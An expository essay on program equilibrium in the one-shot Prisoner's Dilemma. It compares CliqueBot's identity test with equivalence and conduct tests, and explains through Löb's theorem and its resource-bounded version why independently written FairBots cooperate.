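# Conditioning cooperation on how the opponent treats you instead of on whether it is equivalent to you

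## What does a program check when it can read its opponent's code?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the story that gives the game its name, police question two prisoners separately, and each can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by confessing. Each does better by confessing, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives the common reading that the game shows a conflict between individual and group rationality. In the one-shot version, the players meet only once, so neither can repay a defection later.

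The payoffs below are from Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022). Each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's, and higher is better.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is one point better in both cases, so player 1 doesn't need to guess what player 2 will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same reasoning holds for player 2, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither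 player gains by changing their own choice alone.

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces one argument for cooperating to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in 1966. If two fully rational players are in the same position and each knows the other is rational, they will reason alike and so choose alike. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation (3, 3) and mutual defection (1, 1), so each player should cooperate. Howard calls this "clearly an unusual argument" and declines to discuss the questions it raises about free will and backwards causation. He instead replaces the players with computer programs that can read each other, which turns the vague idea that the opponent is "like me" into something a program can check.

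### The program game

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns an action, cooperate or defect. The players then receive the payoffs for that pair of actions. The game also needs a rule for programs that never halt. Oesterheld allows either admitting only programs that are sure to halt or treating a program that runs forever as if it had defected.

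The setting is idealised, but people do commit themselves through documents that others can read. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, count company bylaws and government constitutions as "programs", along with software and the weights of AI models. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs in Python and revise them between rounds after reading each other's earlier code.

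Two very simple programs serve as reference points. Whatever their input, CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. Submitting either one amounts to choosing an action, so the program game contains the original game.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player can earn more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. It is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs. Two DefectBots are one example, because a player facing DefectBot gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, whatever program they submit.

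The dominance argument for defection is no longer conclusive, because it compares a player's two actions while holding the opponent's action fixed. Defection is still a point better against any given action. But in a program game, a player who switches to a program that defects also changes what the opponent's program reads, and so may change the opponent's action.

### How a program can refer to its own code

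The first program to exploit this gap compares the opponent's code with its own, so it needs access to its own code. Tennenholtz points to John von Neumann's idea, from the early days of computing, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that any program, including itself, can read. Most later work assumes that a program can look up its own code. Oesterheld notes that this assumption is convenient but not necessary, because a program that receives only the opponent's code can reconstruct its own.

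It is not obvious how a program can compare its opponent's code with its own. If a programmer pastes the program's complete text into the program as a quotation, the program becomes longer than the quoted text, so the quotation is out of date. Pasting in the new version makes the program longer again.

Howard solves this by storing only half of the program and using that half twice. The program consists of instructions, A, followed by a copy of A in quotation marks. A checks that the opponent's program begins with exactly the quoted text, and that the rest of the opponent's program is the same text in quotation marks. Only an exact copy of the program passes both checks.

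He also wrote this out as a working 37-line program in BASIC. The first 18 lines hold the instructions, the next 18 hold the same instructions stored as data, and the last line marks the end. A loop goes through the stored lines twice, comparing them first with the opponent's instructions and then with the opponent's data. The program prints "Same Program" if every line matches and "Different Program" at the first mismatch. Replacing the two messages with the two actions turns it into a player for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

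A quine is a program that can reproduce its own source code. More generally, Kleene's recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a programmer can write any computable rule as a program that has access to its own text. So a rule can legitimately refer to "my code", and the later programs that check how an opponent responds to them rely on the same theorem.

### CliqueBot

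CliqueBot makes the most direct use of the ability to read its opponent's code. It cooperates if that code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

Several people invented this program independently. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard published his version in 1988 under the name MIRROR, with a note that he had learned of McAfee's result only as his own paper was going to press. Oesterheld's history also lists Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Tennenholtz in 2004. The versions differ in presentation. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that McAfee used a formula from recursion theory, while Howard used BASIC. The name CliqueBot comes from the same group of researchers, in Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and refers to the fact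 that the program cooperates only within the clique of its own copies.

The payoff table is enough to verify that two copies of CliqueBot are in equilibrium. When both players submit CliqueBot, each copy finds a match and cooperates, and each player earns 3. If player 2 submits any other program, player 1's CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects. Player 2 is then in the bottom row of the table, earning 0 if the new program cooperates and 1 if it defects, so switching lowers player 2's payoff from 3 to at most 1. The same is true for player 1, so neither player has a reason to change programs.

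Setting the three programs against one another shows what CliqueBot adds. The row is player 1's program and the column is player 2's.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **DefectBot** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Within this small menu, a player who submits CliqueBot never does worse than one who submits DefectBot, and does better when the opponent has submitted CliqueBot too. Howard makes the point with an imaginary tournament in which five copies of each program all play one another once. With his payoffs, where mutual cooperation is worth 2 instead of 3, each DefectBot collects 9 points and each CliqueBot 13. (On a larger menu the comparison can go the other way. Somebody could write a program that cooperates with DefectBot and with nothing else, although it is hard to see why anybody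 would.)

CliqueBot is also safe in a precise sense defined by Barasz and colleagues, who call a program X *unexploitable* if there is no program Y such that X cooperates with Y while Y defects against X. A player who submits an unexploitable program can never receive the payoff of 0. CliqueBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which reads the same text and cooperates back. DefectBot is also unexploitable, since it never cooperates, but CooperateBot is not, since it cooperates even with DefectBot. As DefectBot shows, being unexploitable is easy alone, and the hard part is combining it with cooperation.

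The CliqueBot equilibrium holds because each player would lose the other's cooperation by deviating. Matching texts are one way to arrange this, but Howard's paper also contains an example that works without them. Two programs, P and Q, each recognise the other and cooperate with it, but neither recognises itself. If both defect against everything else, they form an equilibrium at 3 each by the same arithmetic as above. This counts against Rapoport's view that likeness is what makes cooperation rational, though Howard himself draws the parallel with Rapoport.

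Tennenholtz showed that in any game, if the players agree on a text, programs that compare texts can sustain in equilibrium any achievable payoffs that give each player at least the minimum the others could force on that player. No program equilibrium can produce any other payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this minimum is 1, because a player whose opponent defects can get at most 1.

### One changed comment

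Everything in the equilibrium argument depends on both players having submitted the same file. Suppose that player 1 submits this:

```
# written on Monday
if opponent_code == my_code:
    return Cooperate
else:
    return Defect
```

Player 2 has the same idea and submits this:

```
# written on Tuesday
if opponent_code == my_code:
    return Cooperate
else:
    return Defect
```

The first line of each file is a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program, but the comparison covers the whole file. Player 1's program finds "Tuesday" where its own text has "Monday", so it defects. Player 2's program finds the reverse and also defects. Each player earns 1 instead of 3, the same as if both had submitted DefectBots, although both wanted to cooperate and wrote their programs for that purpose.

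This pair is not an equilibrium, because either player alone could raise their payoff from 1 to 3 by submitting the other's file. If both did this at once, they would swap files and mismatch again.

Howard saw that adding spaces to one line of his program, and making the same change in the stored copy of that line, produces a program that recognises itself but not the original. A population of such programs would split into types that cooperate with their own type and defect against the others, "although the differences between types are minute". Barasz and colleagues compare the result to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". More recently, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, have called Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle".

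CliqueBot works if the players can agree beforehand on one file, character for character, and it takes very little computation to run. LaVictoire and colleagues object that this requires a round of coordination beyond the exchange of code, and for two strangers the objection seems decisive. A program could instead carry a list of acceptable opponents, but its author would have to anticipate each of them, and their authors would have to anticipate it. Howard suggests comparing only the subroutines that handle the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the rest of each program could differ freely. This allows for a different comment elsewhere in the file, but it doesn't help two people who have written the subroutine itself differently or in different programming languages.

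### Three things to check

A more thorough repair is to change what the program checks. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) consider three tests. Under the *identity test*, which CliqueBot uses, a program cooperates if its opponent's code is the same as its own. Under the *equivalence test*, it cooperates if the two programs act the same way against every opponent, even if their code differs. Under the *conduct test*, it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with it.

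An equivalence test would address the complaint that CliqueBot depends on the wording of its opponent's code. But the test demands more than a cooperator needs, and van der Hoek and colleagues add that no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent.

To apply the conduct test, a program has to work out what the opponent's program returns when given the testing program's own code, which again involves self-reference. How the opponent treats other programs is irrelevant, and the wording of its code matters only where it affects that one action. The test is difficult to apply because the opponent may be applying it too. Howard saw that two programs that each simulate their opponent before choosing would run forever. FairBot applies the conduct test without running the opponent, by searching for a proof that the opponent cooperates with it.

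## Why is being equivalent to me more than a cooperator needs?

Rapoport's argument for cooperating depends on the players being alike. Barasz and colleagues quote the version in Howard's paper, which compares the players to two good students who work the same sum and so must get the same answer. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote about the problem in *Scientific American* in 1983, called this reasoning "superrationality". He thought it should be enough to know that the other player has similar mental abilities, a claim that is controversial among decision theorists.

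The two students can predict each other's answers without looking because they are both doing the same thing. But a student who can read the other's paper doesn't need them to be similar, and can also predict the answer of a classmate who uses a different method. Programs that read each other's code are more like the student who can read the other's paper. Similarity is evidence about what the opponent will do, but a program that can establish this directly doesn't need that evidence.

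Likeness is evidence for a conditional claim, that the other player will do whatever I do, while FairBot looks for proof of an unconditional one, that the other player will cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, use this distinction to classify programs. They count CliqueBot as similarity-based, along with CIMCIC, a program that cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, but not FairBot or programs that simulate their opponents. They also point out that we can avoid the philosophical dispute over likeness by looking at the game from the position of the people who submit the programs, since those people face an ordinary strategic choice to which the usual equilibrium analysis applies.

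In a 1987 passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, the game theorist Ken Binmore objects to any reasoning from likeness. He argues that a player must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently. Otherwise, rational players resemble the bridge expert who usually loses but explains that he played correctly and would have won if the others had too. CliqueBot is open to the same complaint. It earns 1 against a FairBot that would have cooperated if CliqueBot had, and the only way to defend that result is to say that the opponent should have submitted a different file.

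Binmore's point about unlike opponents stands without the rest of his view. He considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational, and he also wanted rational players to exploit bad play, which FairBot fails to do when it cooperates with CooperateBot. (PrudentBot, a variant of FairBot, fixes this by also requiring proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot before cooperating.)

### One opponent or all of them

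*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, suggests that a better cooperator than CliqueBot would act on what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. "What the opponent does" could mean what it does against everybody or what it does against me.

Write *me* for the program that applies the test, X for its opponent, and X(Z) for the action that X returns after reading the code of a program Z. The two readings are then:

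- **Equivalence test:** for every program Z, X(Z) = me(Z).
- **Conduct test:** X(me) = C.

The equivalence test covers infinitely many opponents Z, of which the conduct test covers only *me*. If I cooperate with myself, any X that passes the equivalence test also passes the conduct test, because setting Z to *me* gives X(me) = me(me) = C.

The assumption that a program cooperates with itself is necessary. A program equivalent to DefectBot defects against DefectBot, so between programs of that kind, equivalence is evidence that the opponent will defect.

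The converse is false. Barasz and colleagues prove that FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other, but the two programs are not equivalent. Each entry below is the row program's action against the column program.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | C | C | C | D |
| **PrudentBot** | C | C | D | D |

The rows differ only in the CooperateBot column. That difference doesn't affect either player's payoff when FairBot plays PrudentBot, because CooperateBot isn't in the game. The equivalence test would still reject this pair, even though each player earns 3 points.

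### A perfect equivalence tester

One might suspect that the equivalence test is a good criterion that is merely hard to apply. To separate the two issues, suppose that an oracle could tell a program, instantly and without error, whether any two programs are equivalent. A perfect equivalence tester consults this oracle, cooperates with every opponent equivalent to itself, and defects against all others. Its treatment of FairBot follows in a few steps:

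1. The tester is equivalent to itself, so it cooperates with itself.
2. DefectBot defects against the tester. This already differs from what the tester does against itself, so DefectBot is not equivalent to the tester, and the tester defects against it.
3. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot and the tester does not, so the tester defects against CooperateBot.
4. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and the tester does not, so the tester defects against FairBot.

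FairBot therefore finds no proof that the tester cooperates with it, because the tester doesn't, and so FairBot defects too. Each player earns 1 instead of 3. PrudentBot does no better. It agrees with the tester about CooperateBot and DefectBot, but the tester defects against it because it cooperates with FairBot.

The oracle doesn't even guarantee cooperation between two copies of the tester that differ only in one comment, each checking for equivalence to its own file. If they are equivalent, they cooperate with exactly the same opponents. If they are not, each cooperates with itself and defects against the other, so they behave differently. Both cases are consistent, and the tester's definition doesn't settle which is true.

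Two FairBots are in a similar position, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with their code. Löb's theorem, a result about statements that follow from their own provability, shows that they cooperate. An equivalence tester that searched for proofs instead of consulting an oracle could use the same theorem to recognise a copy of itself whose comments had been changed. But this test involves the same circularity as the conduct test, and it still rejects FairBot.

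### What deters a player from switching

A player who switches from a cooperative program to a defecting one also stops being like the opponent, and the threat of losing that likeness might seem to be what sustains the equilibrium.

Suppose that player 1 submits program X, player 2 submits program Y, neither program uses randomness, and the two cooperate with each other. Then the pair is a program equilibrium exactly when X and Y are both unexploitable, so the programs don't need to be equivalent.

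Before either player switches programs, each earns 3 points. The only higher payoff in the table is 4, which player 2 gets by defecting while X cooperates. If X is unexploitable, it cooperates only when player 2's new program does too, so player 2 earns 3 when X cooperates and at most 1 when X defects. Player 2 therefore cannot gain by switching. The same reasoning applies to player 1 if Y is unexploitable.

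For the other direction, suppose X is exploitable. By definition, some program defects against X while X cooperates. Player 2 can switch to that program and earn 4, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

Duclaux and colleagues give the first half of this argument in a single line for two FairBots. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) applies similar reasoning to pairs of different programs. No program can earn more against FairBot, PrudentBot or CIMCIC than it gets from mutual cooperation, so any two of them that cooperate with each other are in equilibrium.

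Equivalence is neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence, and the proof doesn't use any comparison between X and Y. FairBot and PrudentBot are in equilibrium even though they are not equivalent. Two CooperateBots are identical and cooperate, but they are not in equilibrium, because either player can earn 4 by switching to DefectBot.

The definition of "unexploitable" also explains why the conduct test is a natural place to stop. An unexploitable program cooperates only with opponents that would pass its conduct test. It can be stricter, as CliqueBot is, but this adds no protection. The only thing it can gain is the additional point for defecting against an opponent that cooperates anyway, as PrudentBot does against CooperateBot.

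Moving from CliqueBot to FairBot has two disadvantages. CliqueBot defects against a player who changes program at all. FairBot allows rewording, but a player facing it can also switch to CooperateBot and still earn 3, so nothing in the equilibrium keeps players from drifting towards programs that others could exploit. FairBot also can't establish cooperation with CliqueBot. Oesterheld notes that CliqueBot is incompatible with all of the more robust programs, so a player who expects to meet CliqueBots still needs an exact copy of CliqueBot.

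### Confirming one action or infinitely many

If players may submit any program, no general procedure can decide whether an opponent is equivalent to me, or whether it will cooperate with me. For the second question, suppose an opponent's program runs some computation and then cooperates with whoever it is playing. It cooperates with me only if the computation finishes. A procedure that could always determine this would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that.

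In *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, Nakayama (2000) uses Rice's theorem to reach the same conclusion about the equivalence test. The theorem applies to any property that depends only on a program's input-output behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property.

Equivalence is still harder to check than cooperation. If X does cooperate with me, running X on my code will show it after a finite number of steps. I am left unsure only while X keeps running, since it might be about to cooperate or might never stop. No such run can confirm equivalence, because X may have agreed with me about a million opponents and disagree about the next one. Nakayama points out that no procedure can confirm even all the true cases of equivalence, let alone reject the false ones.

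Duclaux and colleagues describe the practical version of this problem. If a player sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, the program's author can make it behave differently on every other input. Finite testing therefore works only if the program cannot distinguish the real game from a test. In the conduct test, the player knows the relevant input in advance, because it is the testing program's own code.

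The difference between checking how an opponent treats me and checking equivalence is clearest when the rules admit only programs that always halt. Suppose X runs some computation for as many steps as there are characters in its opponent's code, then defects if the computation has finished and cooperates otherwise. X always halts, and I can learn how it treats me by running the computation for as many steps as my code has characters. But X is equivalent to CooperateBot only if the computation never finishes, since otherwise X defects against every sufficiently long opponent. Deciding whether X and CooperateBot are equivalent would again mean solving the halting problem.

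In an actual match, the opponent may be trying to simulate me while I simulate it, so FairBot searches for a proof instead. Duclaux and colleagues observe that a successful simulation is itself a proof of how the simulated program behaves, so the two methods are more similar than they seem.

Nakayama also considers a narrower version of the equivalence test that a program can carry out. Nakayama proposes fixing a finite list of instructions that have no effect, and counting two programs as *kin* if they differ only in such instructions added at the end. A program can check this by trying each of the finitely many ways to split the opponent's code into a shorter program plus padding. A program that cooperates with its kin has infinitely many possible partners, while CliqueBot has one.

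This would deal with the Monday and Tuesday comments if the comments came at the end and the list included them. It would not help two people who wrote the same rule in different ways, because their programs have no common ancestor. Nakayama shows that programs cannot solve this by recognising every program that recognises its kin, since that set is also undecidable. The players still have to agree on a list of permitted variations, which is a milder form of CliqueBot's problem.

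### Defecting when in doubt

A conduct tester doesn't need to decide every case. It can cooperate when it has confirmed that the opponent cooperates and defect otherwise. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) prove that FairBot, which they call DUPOC, is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a defector, whatever its proof budget (the maximum length of proof it searches). FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates, and if the proof system is sound, the opponent does cooperate. With a small budget, FairBot may fail to find a proof and defect against an opponent that would have cooperated.

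Ten characters are too few for a proof of anything about an opponent, even that CooperateBot cooperates. If FairBot's proofs were limited to that length, it would defect against everybody, including its own copies. It would behave just like DefectBot, so it would be safe from exploitation.

It matters whether a bot cooperates or defects by default. Critch and colleagues also study CUPOD, FairBot's mirror image, which cooperates unless it proves that the opponent defects. With a budget of ten characters, CUPOD cannot prove that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and earns 0. With a budget of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. So CUPOD's safety, unlike FairBot's, depends on how much it can prove about its opponent.

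An equivalence tester could also defect by default. If it cooperated only after proving that the opponent was equivalent to it, it would be just as hard to exploit as FairBot. This somewhat weakens the argument from decidability, because neither test has to be decidable for a program to use it safely. But the equivalence tester still has to prove more than FairBot does, and it defects for different reasons. FairBot defects against a cooperative opponent only when it fails to find a proof that the opponent cooperates. The equivalence tester also defects against cooperative opponents whose behavior it can prove, if that behavior differs from its own. For example, it could prove exactly how FairBot behaves and would defect because FairBot isn't equivalent to it.

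### Ignoring the wording without testing for equivalence

The attraction of the equivalence test was that it makes the wording of a program irrelevant. FairBot achieves this as a by-product.

Barasz and colleagues prove it for a class of programs called *modal agents*. A modal agent's actions depend only on what it can prove about how the opponent acts against it and against a fixed list of simpler programs. Its proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can encode statements about programs. FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents. FairBot's list is empty, and PrudentBot's contains DefectBot.

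Their Theorem 4.8 states that every modal agent treats provably equivalent opponents alike. Two opponents, Y and Z, are provably equivalent if, for every agent they might face, Peano Arithmetic proves that Y and Z act alike against it.

Suppose there is a proof that Y cooperates with FairBot. By assumption, there is also a proof that Y and Z act alike against FairBot. Together, they prove that Z cooperates with FairBot. The same construction works from Z to Y, so FairBot finds either both proofs of cooperation or neither. The argument is the same for other modal agents, with one such step for each simpler program on the agent's list. For PrudentBot, for instance, Y and Z must also act alike against DefectBot.

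The proof uses only the fact that Y and Z act the same way against FairBot. FairBot never checks whether they are equivalent, and it would treat them alike even if they acted differently against every other program.

The word "provably" matters, though, because if Y and Z both cooperate with FairBot but only Y's cooperation has a proof, FairBot will cooperate with Y and defect against Z. A limited proof budget adds a similar exception. The joined proof for Z is longer than the proof for Y, so FairBot could find the proof for Y within its budget and run out before reaching the one for Z.

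Corollary 4.9 applies the theorem to CliqueBot. CliqueBot cooperates with itself but defects against an equivalent program with different code, so it cannot be a modal agent. A program equivalent to the Monday file has to cooperate with the Monday text and nothing else, even though its own text is different. The Tuesday file is not equivalent to the Monday file, because it cooperates with the Tuesday text instead.

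In Nakayama's analysis, this twin reads the original CliqueBot's code, finds the text it checks for, and cooperates. CliqueBot reads the twin's code, finds a mismatch, and defects. The twin earns 0 and CliqueBot earns 4, although the two programs take the same action against every opponent. The twin also defects against copies of itself.

### Why the test must say "with me"

A conduct test can go wrong in the same way. Barasz and colleagues define JustBot, a program that cooperates if it proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Where FairBot's code refers to its own text, JustBot's code contains a fixed copy of FairBot's text.

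JustBot is equivalent to FairBot because each cooperates with an opponent X exactly when there is a proof that X cooperates with FairBot. But of the two, only JustBot can be exploited. An opponent that cooperates only with programs whose text is exactly FairBot's will cooperate with FairBot. FairBot proves this and cooperates back, so both earn 3. The same opponent defects against JustBot, but JustBot still cooperates because it can prove that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. JustBot then earns 0 and the opponent earns 4.

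Two JustBots cooperate with each other, as two FairBots do, but only the pair of FairBots is an equilibrium. Either player using JustBot could switch to the opponent described above and earn 4 instead of 3. Equivalence only concerns how a program responds to other programs' code, but whether the program is exploitable depends on how others respond to its own code.

Theorem 4.8 limits which opponents can exploit JustBot. A modal agent must treat JustBot and FairBot alike because they are provably equivalent. No modal agent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, so none can exploit JustBot either. Only an opponent that looks at the wording of JustBot's code can do so. Barasz and colleagues don't expect programs like JustBot to arise naturally, but a programmer who wanted to submit FairBot could easily write JustBot by mistake, by pasting in FairBot's published text where the code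 should refer to itself.

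## How can two programs each wait for proof that the other cooperates?

FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Its matches with CooperateBot and DefectBot are easy to predict because neither program's action depends on FairBot's code.

The outcome is much harder to see when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other cooperates. Any proof would apparently have to contain a proof about a proof, and so on forever, but a proof must be finite.

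The two programs cooperate, a result that Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev. Levine calls it "deeply surprising". Critch and colleagues put the puzzle to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, with about five minutes for discussion in small groups. Around 95% guessed that the search would end without finding a proof and the programs would defect.

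Neither FairBot needs the other to move first. Both search the same fixed collection of finite texts for a proof, and whether a text is a proof depends only on the rules of the formal system. So the outcome depends only on whether a suitable proof exists, and Löb's theorem shows that one does.

### Proofs about proofs

The theorem concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is about whole numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to give every statement and every proof a code number. "There is a proof of P" then becomes the claim that some number is the code of a valid proof of P. Logicians write this claim as □P and read it as "P is provable". Because the claim is about numbers, it can appear in PA's own proofs.

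Three facts about the box do most of the work:

1. If PA proves P, then PA also proves □P. Checking a finished proof is a mechanical calculation, and PA can carry it out.
2. If "P implies Q" is provable and P is provable, then Q is provable. Placing the two proofs end to end gives a proof of Q.
3. If P is provable, then it is provable that P is provable. In symbols, □P → □□P.

PA cannot prove a fourth principle, □P → P, for every sentence P, although anyone who trusts PA believes that whatever it proves is true. For example, let P be 0 = 1. Since 0 is not 1, □P → P means that 0 = 1 has no proof, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

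By Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. So PA can prove "if PA proves P, then P is true" only when it can prove P anyway.

Critch and colleagues retell an illustration by the logician Raymond Smullyan, in which a cure works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan argues by Löb's theorem that the cure must work. The argument requires a patient who can reason about what follows from holding a belief, and PA can similarly prove statements about its own proofs.

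The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, which Gödel's coding makes possible. Suppose PA proves □P → P, and let Ψ be the sentence "If this sentence is provable, then P."

1. Suppose for the moment that Ψ is provable. By fact 3, it is also provable that Ψ is provable.
2. Ψ says that P follows from Ψ being provable. By fact 2, joining these proofs gives a proof of P.
3. PA proves □P → P, so P is true.
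4. Steps 1 to 3 started from the supposition that Ψ is provable and arrived at P. They have therefore established "if Ψ is provable, then P", which is Ψ itself. PA can carry out all of these steps, so PA proves Ψ.
5. By fact 1, PA now proves that Ψ is provable. Together with Ψ, this gives P.

The endless chain of proofs about proofs never appears. Ψ refers to itself once, and the argument ends after five steps.

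### Two FairBots written by different people

If the two FairBots are exact copies, then "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" describes both players' actions, and Löb's theorem applies directly to that sentence. CliqueBot can already cooperate with an exact copy, so the more interesting case is two FairBots written independently, for which Barasz and colleagues give a separate proof.

Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA proves each of these lines:

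| | Line | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A, and □A → B | Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does |
| 2 | If □A and □B, then A and B | Both halves of line 1 together |
| 3 | □(A and B) → □A and □B | A proof of "A and B" also yields a proof of each part |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | Lines 3 and 2 |
| 5 | A and B | Löb's theorem, applied to line 4 |

So PA proves that both programs cooperate. FairBot 1 searches for a proof of B, finds one and cooperates. FairBot 2 does the same with A.

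The two programs don't have to be alike for the argument to work. A and B are separate sentences throughout, and only line 1 depends on either program's code. FairBot 1 could be in Python and FairBot 2 in BASIC, with different comments, variable names and ways of organising the search. If PA can prove from the two files that each program cooperates when it finds its proof, the other four lines follow. Each program must be able to interpret the language its opponent is written in. PA doesn't prevent this, because it can describe any computation in any programming language.

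Line 1 also uses only half of FairBot's rule. The other half, "otherwise defect", makes FairBot unexploitable but plays no part in the proof of cooperation. Any program that cooperates whenever its opponent provably cooperates can therefore replace FairBot 2, whatever it does otherwise. This group is much larger than the copies of one file, though it still excludes CliqueBot.

### Two FairBots with contradictory axioms

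Two FairBots can cooperate even when they search for proofs in formal systems that contradict each other. Suppose FairBot 1 uses PA+¬Con(PA), which is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, and FairBot 2 uses PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Barasz and colleagues point out that the two programs still cooperate.

They can do so because everything provable in PA is provable in both of the larger systems. If PA proves B, then FairBot 1 will find a proof of B in its own system and cooperate. If PA proves A, FairBot 2 will find a proof of A and cooperate. Both of these facts are provable in PA, so line 1 holds with the box read as provability in PA, and the rest of the proof also works in PA. The resulting proof of "A and B" doesn't use either of the disputed axioms. In general, two FairBots need to share axioms strong enough to carry out the argument, but their other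 axioms can conflict.

This disagreement threatens FairBot's safety more than it threatens cooperation. The extra axiom in PA+¬Con(PA) is false, assuming, as nearly all mathematicians do, that PA is consistent. An opponent that cooperates exactly when PA proves 0 = 1 therefore never cooperates. But an inconsistent system proves everything, so from the axiom that PA is inconsistent, FairBot 1 can prove that this opponent cooperates. FairBot 1 then cooperates and earns 0. FairBot is unexploitable only when its formal system proves nothing false about its opponents, so its safety depends on which axioms the player chooses.

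### Why FairBot needs a limit on its search

The FairBot in these proofs is not a program that anybody could run. Its rule tells it to defect if no proof exists, but there are infinitely many possible proofs. Against DefectBot, a computer following the rule would keep searching forever and never reach the instruction to defect. (Against another FairBot it would be fine, because the search stops when it arrives at the proof.)

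PA can't prove that the search will fail. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a proof that any one statement is unprovable would also show that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do. No general method works for every opponent either, because deciding whether an arbitrary statement has a proof is as hard as the halting problem. Barasz and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining their agents as formulas of arithmetic. An agent "cooperates" if a certain sentence is true, whether or not any computer could determine that it is.

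The proof budget fixes this by stopping the search after the last text of k characters. FairBot now always halts, but Löb's theorem is no longer enough to show that the two programs cooperate. The theorem guarantees that a proof of mutual cooperation exists but does not limit its length. If the shortest proof has k + 1 characters, both programs end their search without finding it and defect.

Critch (2016) closed this gap by proving a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources. The published paper, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019), lists formal verification software and theorem provers among the systems it covers.

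Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with budget k cooperate". Suppose the formal system can prove the following for every k above some starting point: if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p[k] is true. The theorem says that there is then some threshold above which p[k] is true for every k, and that the system proves this. Critch and colleagues use a version with these conditions:

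- The function f is computable and increasing, and it eventually exceeds a constant multiple of the logarithm of k.
- The system can express facts about numbers, programs and its own proofs, including how long those proofs are.
- Proofs can introduce abbreviations, and the cost of expanding and checking a proof grows only in proportion to its length.

For two copies of FairBot, f(k) is k. If a proof of at most k characters shows that FairBot cooperates with its copy, then FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so the condition holds. For two differently written FairBots, setting f(k) to k/2 satisfies the condition. Each program then has k/2 characters left to turn a proof that both cooperate into a proof that its opponent does.

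The logarithm comes from the number of digits needed to write the budget k. The theorem gives a single proof of fixed length that covers every budget above the threshold. To apply it to a particular budget, the program only has to insert that number. A budget of a million has seven digits and a budget of a billion has ten, so a budget a thousand times larger makes the proof only slightly longer, and the proof fits once the budget is large enough.

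Critch also showed that FairBot can reach mutual cooperation with many programs that aren't copies of it. His condition, *G-fairness*, roughly requires that a program cooperate with any opponent whose cooperation is easy enough to verify. According to Critch and colleagues, a FairBot with a large enough budget cooperates with all such programs. But it defects against an opponent that would cooperate if the opponent's code is too tangled for FairBot to verify that.

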